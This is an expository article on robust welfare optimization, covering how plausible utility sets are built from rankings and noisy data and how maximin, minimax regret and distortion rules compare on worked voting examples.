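# Robust welfare optimization when people's utilities are only partly known

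## Choosing for a group whose utilities are only partly known

Robust welfare optimization is a family of methods for making one choice on behalf of several people when the agent making it does not know their exact utilities, meaning how much each person values each option. The agent may be a committee, an official or a computer program. *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, is motivated by systems that make recommendations to groups, on matters from consumer products to public policy. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) is motivated by the training of AI models on human feedback. In these settings, the agent has some evidence of what people want but much less of how strongly they want it. Robust methods look for a choice that does acceptably well under every set of utilities that fits the evidence.

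### Utilities, lotteries and welfare

A utility function gives each option a number for how much one person values it, so it represents the strength of that person's preferences as well as their order. For example, someone with utilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for options a, b and c ranks them in the same order as someone with utilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, but getting option a matters much more to the first person. A utility profile lists one utility function for each person in the group.

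An agent can pick an option outright or use a lottery, which picks among the options with fixed probabilities. A person's utility for a lottery is the average of her utilities for the options, weighted by those probabilities, so an even chance of a or b is worth 0.5 to the first person above and 0.375 to the second. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that the same mathematics describes dividing a budget or time, with shares in place of probabilities.

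A welfare function turns the utilities of all the people into one number. Three are in common use:

- the sum of the utilities (utilitarian welfare, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham);
- the minimum, that is, the utility of the worst-off person (egalitarian welfare);
- the product (Nash welfare), which some authors replace by the geometric mean, with no effect on which option comes out ahead.

The sum, minimum and product of people's utilities can favour different options even when the agent knows every utility. Suppose that three people each have utilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for options a, b and c, and two people each have 0, 0.7 and 0.3. The sum favours a, with 2.4 against 2.0 for b. The minimum and the product favour b, because a gives two people zero utility while b gives everyone at least 0.2. More evidence about the five people would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what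 counts as a good result for a group. Most of the literature uses the sum.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Adding utilities makes sense only if a unit of one person's utility means the same as a unit of another's. The standard theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives a person's utility function from her preferences among gambles, and it leaves the scale and the zero point free. If she multiplies all her numbers by ten, they describe her preferences just as well, but a different option may now have the largest sum across the group. The economist Lionel Robbins objected to comparing utilities between people for similar reasons in the 1930s. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern social choice theory, wrote that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces his view to the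 neoclassical economics of his time. Boutilier and colleagues assume that people have numerical utilities, that these are comparable and that the goal is to maximize their sum. They accept that none of these assumptions holds in every setting, but argue that all of them hold approximately in fields such as e-commerce, where efficiency is usually the aim.

How much an agent needs to compare different people's utilities depends on the welfare function. The sum requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and the minimum requires comparing how well off people are. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, requires less comparison because doubling all of one person's utilities doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. It still needs a meaningful zero for each person.

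For the sum and the minimum, the usual remedy is normalization, which assumes that everyone's utilities share a common scale. Under unit-sum normalization, each person's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1 over the options. Under unit-range normalization, each person's favourite option has utility 1 and, in many versions, their least favourite has utility 0. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that Arrow credited the 0-to-1 scale to Abraham Kaplan. Unit-sum is more common in work on voting, and Boutilier and colleagues explain it as giving everyone an equal pool of "utility points" to spread over the options.

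Aziz's *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* collects the reasons for normalizing utilities. Normalization gives each person an equal say and removes the incentive to report enormous utilities for everything. Aziz also gives a reason he calls somewhat "self-serving", which is that researchers can prove very little without it. Ebadian and colleagues make this precise for rankings. If utilities can be of any size, some people may care enormously and others hardly at all. Choosing an option uniformly at random, ignoring the rankings, then has as good a worst-case guarantee, up to a constant factor, as any rule that uses them.

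None of these reasons shows that people's actual utilities add up to the same total. Unit-sum gives the same total to someone whose livelihood depends on the decision and someone who barely cares. The choice of scale also matters. A person who is equally happy with two of three options, and has no use for the last one, gets 1/2 from each of the two under unit-sum and 1 from each under unit-range, so unit-sum gives her less weight in any choice between one of those two and the last. Aziz has a partial answer for critics. If an outcome reaches at least half of the highest possible sum of normalized utilities, then no other available outcome gives everyone at least twice as much utility and someone more than twice as much. That conclusion stays true if any person's utilities are rescaled, and it doesn't compare utilities between people.

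### What a ranking leaves open

Agents rarely ask for utilities directly. People find it hard to put numbers on options but much easier to rank them, and their everyday choices already reveal a ranking. A ranking is consistent with a utility function if no option has a higher utility than an option ranked above it. Many different utility functions are consistent with the same ranking, because a ranking doesn't show how large the differences in utility are.

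*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case. Half of a group prefers a to b and the other half prefers b to a. The rankings offer no reason to favour either option, so suppose the agent picks a. Those who prefer a may be almost indifferent, with utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the others have utility 1 for b and 0 for a. Then b would have produced about three times the total welfare.

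In a slightly larger example, five people with unit-sum utilities choose among options a, b and c. Three rank them a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) shows that every unit-sum function consistent with a ranking is a weighted average of a few extreme ones. With three options, these are utility 1 for the top option and 0 for the rest, 1/2 for each of the top two and 0 for the last, and 1/3 for all three. A person's first choice is therefore worth between 1/3 and 1 to her, her second between 0 and 1/2, and her last between 0 and 1/3. Adding these limits over the five people gives the possible range of each option's total welfare.

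| Option | From the three who rank a, b, c | From the two who rank b, c, a | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 to 3 | 0 to 0.67 | 1 to 3.67 |
| b | 0 to 1.5 | 0.67 to 2 | 0.67 to 3.5 |
| c | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The plausible set is the set of all utility profiles that fit the evidence and the stated assumptions. Two profiles in this set can fit the same five rankings but have different best options. In one, the three people care only about a and the other two are indifferent among all the options, so a has a total utility of 3.67 and b and c have 0.67 each. In the other, the three like a and b equally and get no utility from c, while the two care only about b, so b has a total of 3.5, a has 1.5 and c has 0.

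The ranges alone don't show that the totals depend on each other. The totals always add up to 5, one point for each person. The ranges for b and c overlap, but c never beats b. All five people rank b above c, so c can at best tie with b, at 2 each. The remaining choice is between a and b.

The ranges also depend heavily on the normalization. If each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 instead, the total for a is exactly 3 in every plausible profile, because three people rank a first and the other two rank it last. The total for b then lies anywhere between 2 and 5, and the total for c between 0 and 2.

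### Three ways to respond

The simplest approach is to replace the missing utilities with a single best guess. Many familiar voting rules do this in effect by awarding points for each position in a ranking, which Aziz calls "proxy utilities". With three options, the Borda count awards 2, 1 and 0 points. When each person's points are scaled to add up to 1, b totals 2.33 and a totals 2. Plurality voting awards one point for a first place and none for any other, which amounts to guessing that people care only about their favourite, and a wins by 3 to 2. The winner therefore depends on the guess, and the rankings don't show which guess is right.

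An agent can instead maximize expected welfare over a probability distribution on utility profiles. Boutilier and colleagues show that if each person's utility function is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that distribution treats all options alike, the best rule awards points by position. The points for each position equal the expected utility of the option a person ranks there. If each utility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, without normalization, the points for three options are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which is a rescaled Borda count. Here b wins by 3 to 2.75. But if the distribution is uniform over the unit-sum functions that fit each ranking, the points become 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, and a and b tie exactly, at about 2.06 each. The result can therefore depend on which of two neutral-looking distributions the agent uses. When there is no simple formula, Boutilier and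 colleagues choose a rule by its performance on a sample of utility profiles, which someone must be able to supply.

When welfare is the sum of people's utilities, an option's expected welfare depends only on each person's average utility for it. Averaging welfare over the possible utilities therefore leads to the same choice as assuming that everyone has exactly their average utilities. This shortcut fails for the minimum and for Nash welfare, where the spread of the possible utilities also matters.

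An agent that trusts neither a single guess at people's utilities nor a probability distribution over them can judge each option or lottery by how it fares at the plausible utility profile that is worst for it. "Worst" can mean the lowest welfare, the largest shortfall from the best option, or the highest ratio of the best option's welfare to its own, and these measures lead to different rules. The worst-case approach needs no probabilities, but Boutilier and colleagues consider it the least practical of their three models.

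The difference between averaging and guarding corresponds to an old distinction in decision theory between risk and ambiguity. Under risk the probabilities are given, as in roulette, while under ambiguity no single probability distribution is given or accepted. Many people avoid options whose probabilities they do not know, which is called ambiguity aversion.

Worst-case thinking came into the study of voting through computer science. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein modelled voters as having numerical utilities but casting ballots that only rank the options, so a voting rule may miss the option with the most welfare. They measured this loss by distortion, the largest possible ratio of the best option's welfare to the chosen option's. They found that any rule that always names a single winner can have very high distortion, and they limited it by assuming that utilities equal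 Borda scores. Boutilier and colleagues replaced that assumption with unit-sum normalization and allowed the agent to use lotteries. Anshelevich and colleagues describe the research that followed the 2006 paper as driven by worst-case analysis and approximation algorithms, both established tools of theoretical computer science. The general method comes from robust optimization, a branch of operations research in which the decision-maker specifies a set of possible values for the unknown data and picks the decision whose worst result over that set is best.

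## How evidence determines the set of plausible profiles

To apply robust optimization to a group, the agent has to build the plausible set, which operations researchers call an ambiguity set or an uncertainty set. The agent starts with every utility profile and removes those that conflict with what people have said or done, or with its own assumptions about their utilities.

### Rankings, comparisons and choices

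A full ranking gives one inequality for each pair of neighbouring options. If a person ranks a first, b second and c third, her utility for a is at least her utility for b, which is at least her utility for c. A single comparison gives one inequality, and a choice from a menu gives one for each option she didn't choose.

*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) studies voting rules for people who rank only their top few options, and notes that a wider class of utility profiles fits these partial rankings than fits full ones. In the example with five people, suppose each person names only a first choice, three naming a and two naming b. All five might like c exactly as much as their first choice and get no utility from the remaining option. The total utility would then be 2.5 for c, 1.5 for a and 1 for b. With the full rankings, c could never have a higher total than b.

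A choice between lotteries, unlike a ranking, shows something about how strong a person's preferences are. Someone who ranks a, b, c might be offered either b for certain or an even chance of a or c. If she takes b, her utility for b is at least the average of her utilities for a and c, which under unit-sum normalization means at least 1/3. How much a question helps can depend on the answer. If all three people who rank a first take b, then a can beat b by at most 1 in total welfare, whereas the rankings alone allowed a lead of 3. If all three take the lottery instead, each has a utility of at most 1/3 for b, and a lead of 3 is still possible.

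These inequalities are all linear, so each one cuts the set of utility functions along a flat boundary. The set stays convex, meaning it contains every average of its members. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) describes how the set shrinks as the agent asks more questions, and notes that mistakes or noise can make the answers inconsistent. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, all three inequalities hold only if the three utilities are equal. If the agent also assumes that her utilities run from 0 to 1, no utility function fits.

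### Assumptions about shape and structure

When the options are amounts of money or another good, the agent can add assumptions about the shape of the utility function. Armbruster and Delage, in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider all utility functions that fit a person's known choices between lotteries and meet a condition such as risk aversion. A risk-averse person would rather receive a gamble's average payoff for certain than take the gamble. If her utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for $100, and the agent assumes only that she prefers more money to less, her utility for $50 can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Risk aversion raises the lower limit to 1/2. If she would also give up a guaranteed $50 for a 70% chance of $100, the upper limit falls to 0.7.

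Armbruster and Delage also allow for S-shaped functions, where people are risk averse about gains but seek risk to avoid losses, and for prudence, which leads people to save more when their future income becomes riskier. Their approach extends an older one called stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another in the "second-order" sense if everyone who likes money and dislikes risk finds it at least as good. An agent can rank such a pair without asking any questions, but in many pairs neither gamble dominates, and the agent then needs evidence about the particular person.

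These inequalities assume that people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. According to prospect theory, a descriptive theory of choice, people judge gains and losses against a reference point and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. The person who took b over an even chance of a or c may have given the even chance too little weight, in which case her utility for b could be below 1/3. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) therefore builds a joint set of value functions and probability weightings from people's comparisons.

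Other assumptions connect a person's utilities for different options. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* assumes that each option has a list of features, and that a person's utility is the sum of those features, weighted by how much she cares about each. If c lies exactly halfway between a and b on every feature, her utility for c is also halfway between her utilities for a and b, so she can't prefer c to both. Evidence about some options therefore limits her utilities for options she has never compared. But the set excludes her true utilities if she cares about something missing from the list.

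### The corner points for a ranking

With unit-sum utilities and a full ranking, each person's plausible set has one corner point for each r from 1 to m, where m is the number of options. That corner gives utility 1/r to each of her top r options and 0 to the rest. The extreme functions described earlier are the corners for m = 3. Ebadian and colleagues call these functions dichotomous in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*. The five people in the example have the following corners.

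| Top options that share the utility | Utilities for a, b, c if she ranks a, b, c | Utilities for a, b, c if she ranks b, c, a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

To prove this, list a person's utilities in the order of her ranking as v(1), v(2), ..., v(m). They never rise along the list, they are at least 0 and they add up to 1. Set v(m+1) = 0, and give the corner with r top options the weight

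w(r) = r × [v(r) − v(r+1)].

None of these weights is negative. They sum to 1 because each v(k) appears k times with a plus sign and k − 1 times with a minus sign, which leaves v(1) + ... + v(m) = 1. Every corner with r of at least k gives the option in place k a utility of 1/r, so the option's utility in the weighted average is [v(k) − v(k+1)] + [v(k+1) − v(k+2)] + ... + v(m), which simplifies to v(k). Every plausible utility function is therefore a weighted average of the corners.

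Finally, none of the m functions is an average of other plausible functions. If the function for some r were the average of two plausible functions, the weights of those two functions would average 1 at r and 0 everywhere else, because the formula for the weights is linear. Since no weight is negative, both functions would have all their weight at r, so both would equal the function for r.

For example, someone with utilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0 has weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so most of the weight is on caring only about her favourite. Someone with utilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 has weights 0.05, 0.2 and 0.75, so she is close to indifferent.

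### Building a worst profile from corner points

Ebadian and colleagues use the corners to find worst cases. They prove that, whatever option or lottery the agent chooses, the ratio of the best option's total welfare to the chosen one's is highest at some profile in which every person has one of her corner functions.

Suppose for now that the highest ratio, d, is finite. In every plausible profile, each rival option has at most d times the welfare of the agent's choice, and in a worst profile one rival has exactly d times as much. In that worst profile, the rival's welfare minus d times the welfare of the agent's choice is 0. This difference is a sum with one term for each person, her utility for the rival minus d times her utility for the agent's choice. One person's ranking doesn't limit another person's utilities, so each term can take its highest value regardless of the others. Each term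 is also linear in the person's utilities, so its value at any plausible function is a weighted average of its values at her corners and can't exceed the highest of them. If we replace each person's utility function with the corner where her term is highest, the sum does not fall. It can't rise above 0 either, because d is the highest ratio, so the resulting profile consists only of corners and still has the ratio d.

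The ratio is infinite if the agent's choice has zero welfare in some plausible profile. Everyone's first choice has positive utility under unit-sum, so this can happen only if the agent gives no chance to anyone's first choice. The profile in which everyone cares only about their first choice then makes the ratio infinite, and this profile also consists of corners. In the example, this profile rules out choosing c with certainty.

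Suppose instead that the agent chooses a. With b as the rival and d = 3, each person contributes her utility for b minus three times her utility for a. For the three people who rank a first, this contribution is −3, −1 and −2/3 at the corners. For the other two it is 1, 1/2 and −2/3. The highest contributions add up to 3 × (−2/3) + 2 × 1 = 0, so b can have three times the welfare of a but no more. The ratio reaches three when the three people who rank a first are indifferent among all the options and the other two care only about b. The same calculation with c as the rival gives a maximum ratio of 2.

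The five people have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations of corners, but handling each person separately requires only 15 values for each rival. The same argument works for the lowest total welfare and for the largest shortfall from the best option, since both are sums of separate linear terms. Ebadian and colleagues use the same result to build a linear program for the best lottery.

### Sets around learned utilities

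Hard inequalities fit poorly when people sometimes give different answers to the same question. An agent can instead treat the answers as noisy and estimate the utilities behind them. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) describes a simple version, in which the set contains one plausible utility function and every function within some distance of it. Someone still has to choose that distance, and statistical methods provide a way to choose it so that the set contains the true utilities with a stated probability, called its coverage.

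The Bradley–Terry model, a common model of noisy answers, assumes that a person chooses x over y with probability e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)), where u(x) and u(y) are her utilities. If the utilities are equal, she chooses each option half the time. If x is better by 1, she chooses it about 73% of the time, and if x is better by 2, about 88%. How often she contradicts herself therefore shows how strong her preference is. This works only if her errors follow the model, and it still doesn't let us compare people, because someone who answers carefully looks like someone who cares a lot.

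Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply this model to training AI systems on people's comparisons in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and estimate her weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make her answers most probable. They then draw an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around this estimate, narrow in directions where her comparisons provide a lot of information about her weights and wide where they provide little. The agent needs to know who gave each answer, because pooled comparisons may not be enough to determine even the group's average utilities.

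Much of the work on statistical sets is about assigning reviewers to papers at scientific conferences. The papers are treated as the people, and a paper's utility for a reviewer is a score for how well the two match. Cousins, Payan and Zick (2023), in *Into the Unknown*, point out that organizers treat these scores as exact although many are poor guesses. At the AI conference AAAI in 2021, nearly 40% of the scores from one widely used text-matching system were missing.

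Cousins and colleagues build a plausible set from any method of predicting scores. The organizers obtain the true scores for a random sample of T paper–reviewer pairs, for example by asking those reviewers for bids. They calculate the average squared error of the predictions on this sample and add a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2T), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The plausible set contains every table of scores whose average squared distance from the predictions is at most this total. For 95% coverage and a sample of 1,000 pairs, the margin is about 0.04 on scores that run from 0 to 1, regardless of the size of the conference. If the organizers sample some pairs less often than others, the set becomes an ellipsoid that allows larger errors for those pairs.

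Other measures of error produce other shapes. Lobo, Payan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty*, predict whether a reviewer would bid for a paper, and measure errors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. They calculate the average penalty on test data and add a margin for its variation. Their set contains all tables of true values that would keep the penalty below this limit. The penalty is linear in the true values, so the set is a polyhedron, with flat sides like the set for a ranking. They build a separate set for each group of papers and divide δ equally among the groups, so that the sets cover all groups at once with probability 1 − δ. Their experiments use 70% coverage, so with four groups, each group's set would need 92.5% coverage.

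When two sources of evidence each give a set of plausible profiles, an agent can keep only the profiles in both sets, but it has to add the sets' failure probabilities. If each set has 95% coverage, the overlap is guaranteed only 90%. Cousins and colleagues note that taking the overlap is most useful when the sources have different biases and so centre their sets on different points.

### Independent and coupled uncertainty

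The proof for rankings relied on moving each person to a corner without affecting anyone else. This is possible when the plausible set is independent across people, meaning it contains every combination of utility functions that are plausible for each person separately. Lobo and colleagues show that if the sets for different groups are independent, and welfare never falls when a group's utility rises, then welfare is lowest when every group's utility is at its lowest. The agent can find these lowest utilities one group at a time. They defend the assumption by noting that conferences often divide papers into separate tracks. Separate tracks keep the groups from overlapping, but a single prediction model could still make the same kind of error in every track.

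Uncertainty is coupled when one person's utilities limit what another person's can be. For example, a town may know that a new bus line will stop at one end of a street but not at which end. One resident has a utility of 0.8 for the line if the stop is at the east end and 0.2 if it is at the west end, and her neighbour's utilities are the reverse. Their total is 1 in both cases. If the agent records only that each person's utility is 0.2 or 0.8, it has to guard against a total of 0.4, which cannot occur. It would then reject the bus line in favour of an alternative with a guaranteed total of 0.7.

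Coupling can also come from how people vote. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) studies voters who consider the welfare of others as well as their own when they rank the options. Each ranking then yields inequalities that involve everyone's utilities, so the agent can no longer find the plausible utility functions for each voter separately. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) links the parties statistically. It assumes that a few shared factors explain all the parties' utilities, so comparisons from one party improve the estimates for the others. It still constructs a separate confidence set for each party.

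Treating coupled uncertainty as independent only adds profiles to the set, so any guarantee over the larger set still holds, but it can make the worst case much more pessimistic in large groups. Suppose an agent estimates the utility of one option at 0.5 for each of 100 people, for a total of 50, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent uses a separate interval for each person and wants all 100 to hold at once with 95% probability, each interval must extend about 3.5 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and the worst total is about 15. A sphere that limits the combined error with the same coverage puts the worst total at about 39. Even statistically independent errors therefore need a coupled set, because large errors rarely occur in the same direction for many people at once. Cousins and colleagues reject separate intervals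 as "unnecessarily pessimistic" for this reason. An interval for this one total would have a lower limit of about 48, but it would not cover the many other sums the agent must compare when choosing among assignments.

A coupled set can also leave the choice unchanged. Cousins and colleagues prove that if the set is a sphere, the assignment with the best worst case is the one that is best under the estimated scores. Every assignment makes the same number of matches, so the worst case lowers each assignment's total score by the same amount. Optimizing for the worst case leads to useful trade-offs only when the total error is limited and some scores are more uncertain than others.

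### When the set is wrong

If the set leaves out the true profile, the worst case over the set no longer guarantees anything about actual welfare. In the five-person example, an agent that assumes people care only about their first choices, the assumption behind plurality voting, is left with a single profile. It would choose a with no apparent risk, although b may have three times as much welfare. If the set contains a point close to the true scores, a case Cousins and colleagues allow for, the guarantee for the total weakens by no more than the distance between the two.

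A set that is too large keeps the guarantee but makes it less useful. If the agent ignored the five rankings and assumed only unit-sum utilities, each option's total could lie anywhere between 0 and 5, and it could not distinguish a from b or c. Cousins and colleagues show that the gap between an assignment's true welfare and its worst-case welfare can be as large as the width of the set allows. Better predictions narrow the set without lowering its coverage. An agent can also narrow it by accepting a higher probability of failure.

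Cousins and colleagues say that sets based on a normal distribution have their stated coverage only if the model has no error, which is "not a safe assumption generally". Sets based on test data avoid that assumption, but the test cases must represent the cases the agent will face. Checking for contradictions catches only some mistakes, because a person can give wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

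She may also do so on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues examine the method of Zhong and colleagues, which chooses the policy with the highest worst-case welfare over the parties' confidence sets. In their example, one person disagrees with all the others and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The method then selects a policy with almost no welfare, although a far better one is available. Collecting more comparisons from her does not help, because it only narrows the set around the utilities she pretends to have.

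## Three worst-case rules and how they differ

Once an agent has a plausible set, it still has to decide whether to judge a choice by its lowest welfare, its largest shortfall or its highest ratio. Write W(x, u) for the total welfare of an option or lottery x at the utility profile u, and W*(u) for the welfare of the best option at u. With the minimum and maximum taken over every profile u in the plausible set, the three rules are:

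- maximin welfare: choose the x with the highest min W(x, u);
- minimax regret: choose the x with the lowest max [W*(u) − W(x, u)];
- minimum distortion: choose the x with the lowest max [W*(u) / W(x, u)].

Maximin goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald and regret to Leonard Savage, both writing around 1950. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, describe maximin as protection against bad scenarios, and regret and the ratio as protection against missing out in good ones. Their ratio is the inverse of distortion, so they maximize it, whereas the voting literature minimizes distortion. They also point out that each rule follows from its own set of natural axioms, and that these sets are incompatible.

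Regret and distortion can show that an agent already knows enough. If an option's largest regret is zero, it is the best option at every plausible profile, as Lu and Boutilier note in *Multi-winner Social Choice with Incomplete Preferences* for choices from partial rankings. A distortion of 1 means the same thing. No value of an option's lowest welfare can show this, because even a low value may be the best achievable.

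### Choosing a single option

In the running example, three people rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, and each person's utilities sum to 1. If the agent must choose one option outright, the rules give these figures.

| Option | Lowest welfare | Largest regret | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 0.67 | 3 | 5.5 |
| c | 0 | 3.5 | unlimited |

For a, all three figures come from the profile in which a's total is 1 and b's is 3. For b, they come from the profile in which a's total is 3.67 and b's is 0.67. All three rules therefore choose a.

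Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, derive formulas that explain this agreement. To find the largest regret of x, take each rival y in turn. Everyone who ranks y above x adds 1 divided by y's place in her ranking, because she could split her utility equally among her options down to y and get nothing from x. Everyone else adds nothing, because she could be indifferent between the two. The largest regret is the highest such sum over all the rivals. (Caragiannis and colleagues then divide by the number of people.) The distortion of x is

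1 + m × (largest regret of x) / (number of first places for x),

where m is the number of options. The lowest possible welfare of x is its number of first places divided by m, since a person's first choice is worth at least 1/m to her and any other option may be worth nothing. So the formula can also be written as

distortion = 1 + largest regret / lowest welfare.

This gives 1 + 2/1 = 3 for a and 1 + 3/0.67 = 5.5 for b. An option with the highest minimum welfare and the lowest regret must also have the lowest distortion. It also follows that maximin without lotteries is plurality voting, which counts only first places.

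The rules can disagree when first places are a poor guide to the rest of the rankings. Suppose nine people rank four options. Three rank them a, b, c, d, two rank them b, c, d, a, two rank them c, b, d, a, and two rank them d, b, c, a. Option a has a higher lowest welfare than b (3/4 against 1/2) and a lower distortion (6.33 against 7), so both maximin and distortion favour a. But six of the nine rank a last, and everyone ranks b first or second. The largest regret is 4 for a and 3 for b, so minimax regret favours b.

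### Choosing a lottery

If the agent can use a lottery, the rules lead to different choices even in the five-person example. Everyone ranks b above c, so moving probability from c to b never lowers total welfare. We therefore need to consider only lotteries that choose a with probability p and b otherwise.

To minimize the largest regret, the agent compares two possible losses. Option a can be better than b by at most 3, in which case the lottery falls short of a by 3(1 − p). Option b can be better than a by at most 2, in which case the lottery falls short of b by 2p. Raising p reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the largest regret is smallest when the two are equal. This happens at p = 3/5, where both are 1.2.

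For distortion, the same two profiles matter. When a has welfare 3.67 and b has 0.67, the ratio of a's welfare to the lottery's is 11/(9p + 2). When b has 3 and a has 1, the ratio of b's welfare to the lottery's is 3/(3 − 2p). The two ratios are equal at p = 27/49, or about 0.55, where the distortion is 49/31, or about 1.58. The corner-point method of Ebadian and colleagues confirms that no other plausible profile gives a higher ratio.

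Maximin requires p = 1/3, and the next subsection explains why. The table compares these lotteries with choosing option a with certainty and with the uniform lottery, which gives every option the same chance.

| Probabilities of a, b, c | Lowest welfare | Largest regret | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3/5, 2/5, 0 (minimax regret) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 27/49, 22/49, 0 (minimum distortion) | 1.45 | 1.35 | 1.58 |
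| 1/3, 2/3, 0 (maximin) | 1.67 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (also maximin) | 1.67 | 2 | 2.2 |

The last two rows have identical figures, although everyone prefers b to c. In both rows, regret and distortion are worst at the profile where three people care only about a and the others are indifferent. Options b and c are worth the same there.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a general argument for mixing. His planner chooses between two medical treatments, A and B, knowing only that the average outcome lies between L_A and U_A under A and between L_B and U_B under B. Giving everyone A risks one kind of error and giving everyone B risks the other. Dividing the patients makes both errors certain to some degree but limits their size. Minimax regret gives B to a fraction

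(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

of them. Applying this formula to the ranges of total welfare in the five-person example would give b a probability of 0.45 rather than 0.4. The ranges suggest that b could beat a by 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, but the highest total for b and the lowest for a never occur in the same profile.

In Manski's problem, maximin never divides the patients between the two treatments. Both treatments could be at their lower limits together, so mixing them offers no protection, and the planner picks the one whose lower limit is higher. But under unit-sum normalization, utility that a person doesn't get from one option must come from another. Options a and b can't both be at their lowest totals together, so a lottery between them has a better worst case than either option alone.

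### Why maximin can ignore the votes

The uniform lottery is optimal under maximin for any set of rankings with unit-sum utilities. Because a ranking allows ties in utility, one plausible profile has everyone indifferent among all m options. Each person then gets 1/m whatever the agent does, so the total for n people is n/m, and no lottery can have a worst case above this. The uniform lottery reaches this bound because it gives each person the average of her utilities, which is 1/m since they add up to 1. Its total is therefore n/m at every profile, a fact that Boutilier and colleagues use as a floor for their own rule.

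An agent that follows maximin could therefore ignore the ballots. In the five-person example, it could give c a probability of 1/3 even though all five people rank b above c. Excluding exact ties from the plausible set doesn't fix this, because the remaining profiles can still be arbitrarily close to complete indifference.

Asking more questions doesn't raise the worst case either, as long as the questions are comparisons. Someone who is indifferent among the options is also indifferent among all lotteries over them, so any answer is consistent with her indifference. Suppose again that the three people who rank a first would all take b for certain over an even chance of a or c. Choosing b now guarantees a total of 5/3, the same as the uniform lottery. Under minimax regret, the same answers do improve the guarantee. They limit a's lead over b in total utility to 1, which lowers the best probability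 for a from 3/5 to 1/3 and the largest regret from 1.2 to 0.67.

When everyone is indifferent between all the options, every choice has a regret of zero and a ratio of 1, so this profile has no effect on worst-case regret or distortion. It does limit maximin, even though it is the only profile at which the agent's choice makes no difference to anybody.

The proof also shows which other lotteries are optimal. Each person's worst-case utility is at most 1/m, because she may be indifferent between all the options. The total reaches n/m only if everyone is guaranteed 1/m. The corner points of a person's plausible set show that she is guaranteed this much exactly when, for every r, her top r options have a combined probability of at least r/m. A lottery is therefore optimal exactly when nobody would prefer the uniform lottery to it under any plausible utility function. In the example, a must have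 a probability of at least 1/3 because three people rank it first, and b and c together must have at least 2/3 because the other two rank a last. So a has exactly 1/3, b has at least 1/3 and c has the rest.

This gives each person a kind of veto, because any option that someone ranks last can have a probability of at most 1/m. If 99 people prefer a to b and one person prefers b to a, the only optimal lottery is a coin toss, which always gives a total of 50. Choosing a could give 99, but it could also give 49.5 if the 99 are indifferent and the one person cares. The agent chooses the coin toss to avoid that possible loss of half a unit.

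### Repairing maximin

Manski reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance. One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. Maximin as defined above can violate this, but only when there are ties. The simplest repair is to discard every dominated lottery from the tied ones. In the five-person example, the agent then moves all of c's probability to b, choosing a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3. The repair works well when everyone ranks the same option first, because it then selects that option with certainty. It changes nothing in the example with 99 people and one dissenter, because no other lottery ties with the coin toss or dominates it.

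Another way to break ties is by the best case. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, studies players who know nothing about each other's preferences. In one of his games, two people try to meet on a street with four possible meeting places, and the first will go to one end or the other. Wherever the second goes, the worst outcome is that they miss each other, so maximin treats all four places alike, including the two in the middle, where they are certain not to meet. Nehama's rule maximizes the worst outcome and breaks ties by the best outcome, which rules out the two middle places. In the voting example, it also selects the lottery that gives 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b, whose total can be as high as 2.83, whereas the uniform lottery always yields 1.67.

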